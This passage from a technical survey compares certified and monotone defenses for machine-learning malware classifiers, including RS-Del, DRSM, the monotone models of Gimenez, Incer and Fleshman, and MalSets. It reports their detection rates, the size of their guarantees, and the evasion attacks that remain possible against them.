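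The copying takes time. For a one-megabyte file, making 1,000 copies took about nine seconds, and running MalConv on them took less than a tenth of a second. Certifying the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files, in a run that deleted 95% of the bytes, took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while plain MalConv classified them all in five minutes. Huang and colleagues had not optimized their code, and making the copies in parallel should help.

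### The size of published attacks

Whether a radius of 128 bytes is large depends on how much attackers change. Huang and colleagues measured the median edit distance of five published attacks and tested the attacks on 500 malicious Sleipnir2 files. The version of RS-Del in these tests deleted 97% of the bytes, which limits its certified radius to 22 bytes. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded.

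| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Plain MalConv | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that don't affect how the program runs | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| HDOS | Old header bytes that Windows no longer uses | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Disp | Position of the code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack | Unused space in and after the sections | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
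| GAMMA | Sections from harmless programs, added at the end | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The two attacks that changed a median of fewer than 128 bytes almost never worked on the unprotected classifier. The three that worked changed over 100 times as many bytes as that certificate allows. On VTFeed, Slack's success rate fell from 96.0% against plain MalConv to 43.9% against RS-Del, but GAMMA's rose from 76.2% to 100%. RS-Del may still help against attacks outside its radius, but these results don't show that it does reliably.

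RS-Del can't simply be tuned to cover such attacks. To certify a file against 17,200 edits, even with a unanimous vote, RS-Del would have to keep only about one byte in 25,000. A file of 250,000 bytes would be left with about ten bytes, chosen at random, and no classifier could do much with them. Lowering the share of votes needed for "malicious" to 5% would raise the number of bytes kept to about 44.

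A guarantee against 128 edits still has some value. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files, and in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could avoid most of those matches with changes small enough for an RS-Del certificate to cover.

DRSM's certificates allow far more bytes to change, but they hold only if the attacker changes a single block. Disp and Slack change many places, and GAMMA adds more than DRSM's whole 2-megabyte input can hold. Gibert and colleagues object that a radius of 128 bytes is too small because attacks usually change thousands. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks aren't confined to one block. Both objections are fair, though Gibert and colleagues' formula for several changes answers part of the second. Each additional change still uses up votes.

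No later work seems to have changed these figures much. An April 2026 comparison by Giri and colleagues lists no certificate for file edits more recent than CertRob, though it omits RS-Del. Their own certificates, discussed earlier, concern feature vectors. They also tested a version of MalConv with noise added to the lists of numbers that represent the bytes, but they did not certify it against edits to the bytes. After they corrupted 40% of each file's bytes, this version was 94.76% accurate, while ordinary MalConv fell to 65.54% because it flagged nearly everything.

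For Windows programs, the best published results are about 91% of test files certified against 128 edits anywhere in the file, and about 54% certified against overwriting one block of up to 87,000 bytes. The two percentages come from different test sets, so they can't be compared directly.

### When the certified file is harmless

Both of those percentages include harmless files, for which a certificate means that the verdict stays "harmless" after any permitted edit. With 8 windows, DRSM's certificates cover overwriting any block of up to 262,000 bytes. Anderson and Roth's example file from the first section is 33,334 bytes long. An attacker could take a certified harmless program and overwrite the code where it starts running with malicious code of that size, and the certificate would guarantee that DRSM still classifies the result as harmless.

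Robustness at a harmless file is therefore desirable only for edits too small to make the program malicious, and nobody knows exactly how small that is. Even RS-Del's median radius of 137 bytes may be enough to add a few instructions that launch something malicious. Chen and colleagues require their properties only of malicious documents, so they avoid certifying that a harmless document will still be classified as harmless after malicious content is added. Their third network nevertheless missed every harmless document with malicious content added. Flagging a file as malware on 5% of the votes cuts RS-Del's median radius for harmless files to 10 bytes. Huang and colleagues present this as a drawback of getting a larger radius for malware, but it may be an advantage in a malware classifier.

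## Can a guarantee hold for every file without a definition of malware?

Each certificate described so far is for one file, whereas a global property covers every possible input. The first section proved a global property of the toy detector, that it calls every file with $a = 0$ harmless, but the proof didn't show whether those files are harmless.

A more useful kind of global property compares a classifier's verdicts on two files, so its formula doesn't need the predicate $\mathrm{Mal}$. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) classes such properties as hyperproperties, which relate several runs of a program instead of describing one. The formula doesn't need the set $X$ of files that people will meet either. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out that such a property covers every input, including meaningless noise,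 so a proof of it also covers the real files.

No useful classifier can satisfy a global version of local robustness, which would require any two nearby vectors to get the same verdict. Any detector that gives both verdicts must switch somewhere. The toy detector, for example, flags a file with $a = 1$ and $b = 3.9$ but not one with $a = 1$ and $b = 4.1$. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) mentions a weaker version that lets the verdict change only near the boundary between classes. Malware detection allows another solution, because the attacker wants to change the verdict in only one direction.

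### Evidence that an attacker can't cancel

A monotone classifier is one whose score never falls when any feature rises. Write $v \le v'$ if every feature in $v'$ is at least as large as in $v$. Then the property is

$$v \le v' \;\Rightarrow\; s(v) \le s(v').$$

The toy detector, which scores files as $3a - 0.5b$, breaks this rule because adding text strings lowers the score. Dropping the negative weight leaves $3a$, which follows the rule. A malicious file with $a = 1$ now scores 3 however many strings, sections or unused imports its author adds. The guarantee covers additions of any size, so it has no certified radius.

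But the strings helped the old detector pass some harmless programs. A large debugger with $a = 1$ and 1,000 strings used to score $-2$ and pass. It now scores 3, as does every other harmless program that imports the memory-writing function, so the new detector wrongly flags them all.

No monotone detector can fix this completely with the same two features. The known malicious sample has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the smaller debugger from the first section has $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Since neither of the debugger's values is lower, any monotone detector that flags the malware must flag the debugger too. The same happens whenever a harmless file has at least as much of every feature as a malicious one. Better features might allow a monotone detector to distinguish such files, but more training data can't.

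### From feature vectors to programs

An attacker changes programs, so a proof about vectors needs one more step to cover them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) adds that step by ordering programs. Let $M$ be the set of changes the threat model allows. Write $x \preceq_M x'$ if some sequence of those changes turns program $x$ into program $x'$. Many pairs of programs are unordered because neither can become the other. Some pairs are ordered both ways, for instance if the attacker can both add and remove a section.

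A detector is robust for $M$ if no allowed sequence turns a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one:

$$x \preceq_M x' \text{ and } s(\phi(x)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; s(\phi(x')) \ge \tau.$$

Two conditions are enough to prove this. The features must be monotone, meaning that allowed changes never lower any of them, and the classifier must be monotone too. If $x \preceq_M x'$, the first condition gives $\phi(x) \le \phi(x')$ and the second then gives $s(\phi(x)) \le s(\phi(x'))$. So if the original program reached the threshold, the changed program does too, however many allowed changes were made.

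Gimenez and colleagues also state a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. For example, a single feature can replace the feature vector, with value 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 otherwise. Because the detector is robust, allowed changes can never lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that outputs the feature's value is monotone.

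The paper's proof orders programs by score instead of verdict, which assumes more than its definition of robustness guarantees. A robust detector's score may fall from 0.9 to 0.8 under an allowed change, as long as the threshold is below 0.8. Ordering programs by verdict avoids the problem.

The converse means that a search for robust detectors can be limited to monotone ones without missing any, as long as the features can also change. It doesn't help find those features, because the construction above starts from an existing robust detector. It also doesn't imply that every robust detector is monotone in its original features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite the result as showing that a score that never decreases is sufficient and necessary for robustness to additions. "Necessary" is too strong unless the features can change, and they later describe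 the monotonicity of their own score as a stronger property than robustness requires.

### Why byte histograms break the proof

The first condition rules out some of the standard EMBER features, including the byte histogram. If an attacker doubles the length of Anderson and Roth's example file by appending letters, the share of zero bytes halves, even though none were removed.

The same problem arises with other byte values. Since the shares add up to 1, any edit that raises one must lower another. Treating some shares as evidence of harmlessness doesn't help, because an attacker can raise or lower any share by choosing which bytes to append. The count of zeros would have stayed the same, so counts can satisfy the condition when the attacker only appends.

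Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that they considered hard to change in an attacker's favor without the malware's source code. These include the number of sections, the number of functions a program imports, and signs that someone has removed a signature or altered the old DOS header.

### Forty features against EMBER

They compared the two sets of features on malware from 670 families and on harmless programs from a Windows installation and online software collections. The training set had 12,000 files of each kind, and the test set had 55,000 malicious files and 4,611 harmless ones. For each classifier, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that it had caught, with 60 seconds for each attack.

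The table gives two percentages for each combination. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gets 50%. Robustness is the share of the 200 files that no attack got past the classifier. (The paper defines robustness as the share that at least one attack evaded, but its tables must mean the reverse. They give 0% for the nearest-neighbour classifier, on which every attack succeeded according to the text.)

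| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

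No attack evaded the monotone trees on the 40 features, but their AUC means that they rated the benign file as more suspicious in nearly one in four pairs of a malicious and a benign file. The ordinary trees on EMBER features made this mistake in only one pair in 40, but the attacks evaded them with 50 of the 200 files.

Most of the measured robustness came from the choice of features. Ordinary trees on the same 40 features lost only two files, and the ordinary network lost none. The experiment can't reliably distinguish these classifiers from the monotone ones, because by the rule of three even a perfect result on 200 files is compatible with an evasion rate of 1.5%. The monotone trees also have the proof, but their AUC is 16 points lower. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest on 40 features, which has no proof.

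In the EMBER columns, where only the classifier is monotone, the monotone trees were no more robust than the ordinary ones, and the monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one. The second half of the proof does not apply here because an attacker can lower the features.

### Learning features that only rise

Choosing features by hand takes an expert who knows what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), which tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker might be able to replace a call to CreateFile with a call to an equivalent function. The count for CreateFile falls by 1 and the count for the other function rises by 1, so neither count is monotone. Their sum doesn't change, so a monotone classifier can safely use it.

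ERDALT looks for such combinations with a linear layer $L$, which computes weighted sums of the original features and passes them to a monotone network. During training, a penalty pushes $L$ towards weights for which no example attack lowers any sum. If an attack consists of several changes that shift the feature vector by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, then

$$L(\phi(x')) - L(\phi(x)) = L(\delta_1) + \dots + L(\delta_n).$$

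If none of the terms on the right has a negative entry, the whole attack can't lower any input to the monotone network, so it can't lower the score.

The argument requires a complete list of possible shifts, which the designers can't have if attackers invent new changes. It also assumes that a given change shifts every program's vector by the same amount. This is true of swapping one function call for another but not of padding, since 1,000 extra bytes alter the shares in a small file much more than in a large one. The name includes the word "empirically" because of these limits.

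With 1,033 example attacks, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0% on EMBER features. Its robustness fell to 91.0% without the monotone network and to 71.5% without the linear layer. Adding adversarial training stopped every attack but cut the AUC to 85.5%.

Gimenez and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They discarded every feature that any of the eight example attacks had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest. The forest reached an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the attacks succeeded against it. But a random forest isn't monotone, so an attacker might still evade it by raising the remaining features in a way that none of these attacks did.

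### The price in missed malware

Seven years earlier, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured how much performance a classifier loses by being monotonic, using a larger collection of 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal. Their features came from static analysis and from running the programs in a closed environment. For each of 13 categories of features, they considered what an attacker could change with little effort, and they kept eight categories.

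The researchers had to redesign several features to make them monotone. They merged the separate features for each packer into one that records whether the file is packed, because an attacker can easily switch packers. They also merged ordinary imports with functions that a program looks up while running, which deals with the trick that defeated the toy detector earlier.

Signatures were harder to include because they are evidence of harmlessness, which a monotone classifier normally can't use. Incer and colleagues reversed the feature, so that it is 1 if a given trusted company has *not* signed the file. Reversing a feature this way lets the classifier use evidence of harmlessness if that evidence is hard to fake. Attackers can easily strip a signature, which raises the feature, but they would have trouble getting one from Microsoft or Dell.

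The researchers trained on older scans and tested on newer ones at five dates. On average, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% with a rate of 0.9%. They describe the difference of about 13 points as detection given up for security. Because the monotone classifier also discarded features, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the monotone constraint.

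They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one did. Each classifier needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%. One combination caught 73% of the malware. The monotone classifier flagged 56% of all the malware, and no allowed change could hide those files. An attacker could still try to hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier had flagged.

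Microsoft says that this work inspired it to add monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. It later ran three of them alongside ordinary classifiers. The company reports that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. This is evidence that the idea is useful outside a laboratory, though the company's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and one widespread malicious file could account for many of those devices.

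The constraint can also be applied to a neural network. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers whose weights can't be negative, by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. They tried this on MalConv and on a linear model that looks for particular sequences of six bytes. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier but could only add content to a file.

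| Classifier | Accuracy | Malware caught | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

Appending the 41 most harmless-looking sequences was enough to hide every file from the ordinary linear model. The non-negative versions stopped almost all of these evasions, but both missed around 11% of unaltered malware, compared with 3% or less without the constraint. Fleshman and colleagues argue that misses are the better kind of error for a security product. That is a fair point, but the constraint doesn't seem to have reduced false alarms in exchange. If half of the test files were malicious, which fits the published figures, all four classifiers flagged about 8% or 9% of the harmless files.

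In theory, the 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a special padding value, and after training, that value slightly raised the malware score. When an attacker appended a section, it replaced some of the padding, so adding bytes to the file could lower its score. Fixing the padding value at zero would solve this problem, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded non-negative MalConv by appending bytes.

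*Mal2GCN* applies the same constraint to a classifier that reads a graph of which functions in a program call which others. The classifier has two networks in sequence, and constraining only one of them left it vulnerable to attacks that add code. The proof holds only if every stage between the file and the score is monotone.

Monotonicity also suits dynamic analysis. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, the classifier reads a log of what a program does, and each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. Once the classifier has flagged a program, harmless-looking activity later in the log can't remove the flag.

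### Can the cost be avoided?

Herzog and colleagues think poor features cause much of the performance loss in monotone classifiers. Android classifiers usually use a fixed list of text strings, such as permissions and function names, that researchers choose at training time. In the study's dataset, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A monotone classifier with a fixed list can't use any of these new strings as evidence.

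Their detector, MalSets, passes each string in an app to a language-processing model that turns it into a list of numbers, and a small network then converts that list into another. MalSets keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's strings and adds the results with non-negative weights. If $r(S)$ is the list of largest values for a set of strings $S$, and the attacker adds a set $o$, then in every position

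$$r(S \cup o) = \max\big(r(S),\, r(o)\big) \ge r(S).$$

The score can't fall, even though the network that processes each string isn't monotone.

MalSets was tested on apps from 2021 to 2024 against five kinds of attack, each adding as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the attacks evaded it, as the proof requires. More surprisingly, MalSets reportedly also matches the best ordinary detectors when nobody is attacking. That would make the performance lost to security much smaller than Incer's 13 points suggest, at least for Android, though this is a single recent result.

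Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't flag malware without raising false alarms if the malware differs from harmless software only in lacking harmless features.

### Other properties of the same kind

Monotonicity is a strict rule, and some features are useful even though attackers can change them at will. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define five global properties, several of which limit the influence of such "low-cost" features without banning them. (The first author also led the PDF study in the previous section.)

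- **Monotonicity:** raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it for features that count as evidence of harmlessness.
- **Stability:** replacing the value of one low-cost feature with any other value moves the score by at most a fixed amount $c$.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier is at least, say, 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing low-cost features can't make it "harmless".
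- **Redundancy:** to reverse a confident verdict, an attacker must change low-cost features from several groups at once.
- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to all the features at once move the score by only a limited amount.

None of the five properties depends on an input's correct label. The verifier checks each one by representing two unknown inputs and the classifier's score for each as a set of equations. A solver then searches for a pair that violates the property. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.

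If the solver finds a pair, the training software uses it to repair the classifier. One example concerns web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Such pages tend to run many background tasks, so the score should rise with the number of tasks. The solver found that a page with one task scored higher than an otherwise identical page with three. The software added a constraint that forbids this and retrained the classifier, and the solver's second check found no violation.

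Chen and colleagues tested the method on these mining pages, on Twitter spam accounts and on links in Twitter spam, but not on program files. For spam accounts, an ordinary tree-based classifier caught 87.0% with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, while a classifier with all five properties caught 81.6% with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. For mining pages, the ordinary classifier and one with four of the properties both caught everything, but the false alarm rate was 0.3% for the ordinary classifier and 3.2% for the one with the properties.

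Monotonicity alone reduced performance very little here. Monotone trees caught 86.7% of the spam accounts with 2.7% false alarms. One reason may be that only six of the 15 features had to be monotone, and two of those could count as evidence that an account was legitimate. One of the two was having many followers. The researchers found that accounts with more followers sold for more on an underground forum, and concluded that this evidence is expensive to fake.

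With the high-confidence property, it can be worth keeping features that attackers control. A spam-link classifier with this property caught 97.6% of spam links, while trees of the same size that used only features an attacker can't easily change caught 79.9%. The first classifier's false alarm rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary trees.

These classifiers have between seven and 25 features, far fewer than the 2,381 in an EMBER vector. Even so, the median training time was 25 minutes for the smallest dataset and three days for the largest, compared with one minute for ordinary trees. It is not known whether the method could handle a full malware classifier. Monotonicity is easier to scale because the learning algorithm can build it in. Incer's monotonic classifier, for example, has roughly 100,000 features.

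### What attackers can still do

A monotone classifier protects only against the changes in its threat model, and most of the work above assumes that attackers add content. Fleshman and colleagues defend this assumption by citing a survey in which nine of ten attacks on PDF detectors only added content. But Xu and colleagues also deleted content in their search for evasive PDFs, which was completely successful. If a defense makes adding content useless, attackers have more reason to learn to delete content.

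Packing is the most obvious way to remove evidence from a program. A packer doesn't need the source code, and it usually replaces the list of imports with a much shorter one. This could lower the number of imported functions, one of the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues rely on. Their proof would still be correct, but $M$ would have to exclude packing. Fleshman and colleagues explicitly exclude packing and leave it to dynamic analysis. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation, though they acknowledge that attackers can do both.

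Malware authors can get trusted signatures, although Incer and colleagues argued carefully for assuming this was infeasible. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and names LockerGoga, a ransomware program used against industrial firms in 2019, as an example of signed malware. Incer's team trusted only a short list of signers, which would keep out a newly invented company but not someone who had stolen the signing key of a company on the list.

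The guarantee also covers a file's variants only if the classifier flags the original file. In Incer's tests, the classifier missed about 38% of the malware, and that share grew over time. The monotone classifier trained on scans up to February 2014 caught 56.7% of the malware in the next scans but only 32.7% in scans from June, even though its robustness guarantee still held.

The one-line program that flags every file is monotone and has all five of Chen's properties, because its score never changes. The same is true of a program that flags nothing. These proofs, too, should be reported with the classifier's measured false-alarm and detection rates.

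The guarantee still depends partly on a definition of malware, because whoever writes down $M$ assumes that the allowed changes never turn a malicious program into a harmless one. That assumption is reasonable if the changes only add padding, but less so if they include anything a developer might add. Suppose the maker of an unwanted browser toolbar adds a clear notice, a request for permission and a working uninstaller, which would meet several of Microsoft's criteria for acceptable software. If these additions only raise feature values, a monotone classifier that flagged the old toolbar must also flag the new one.
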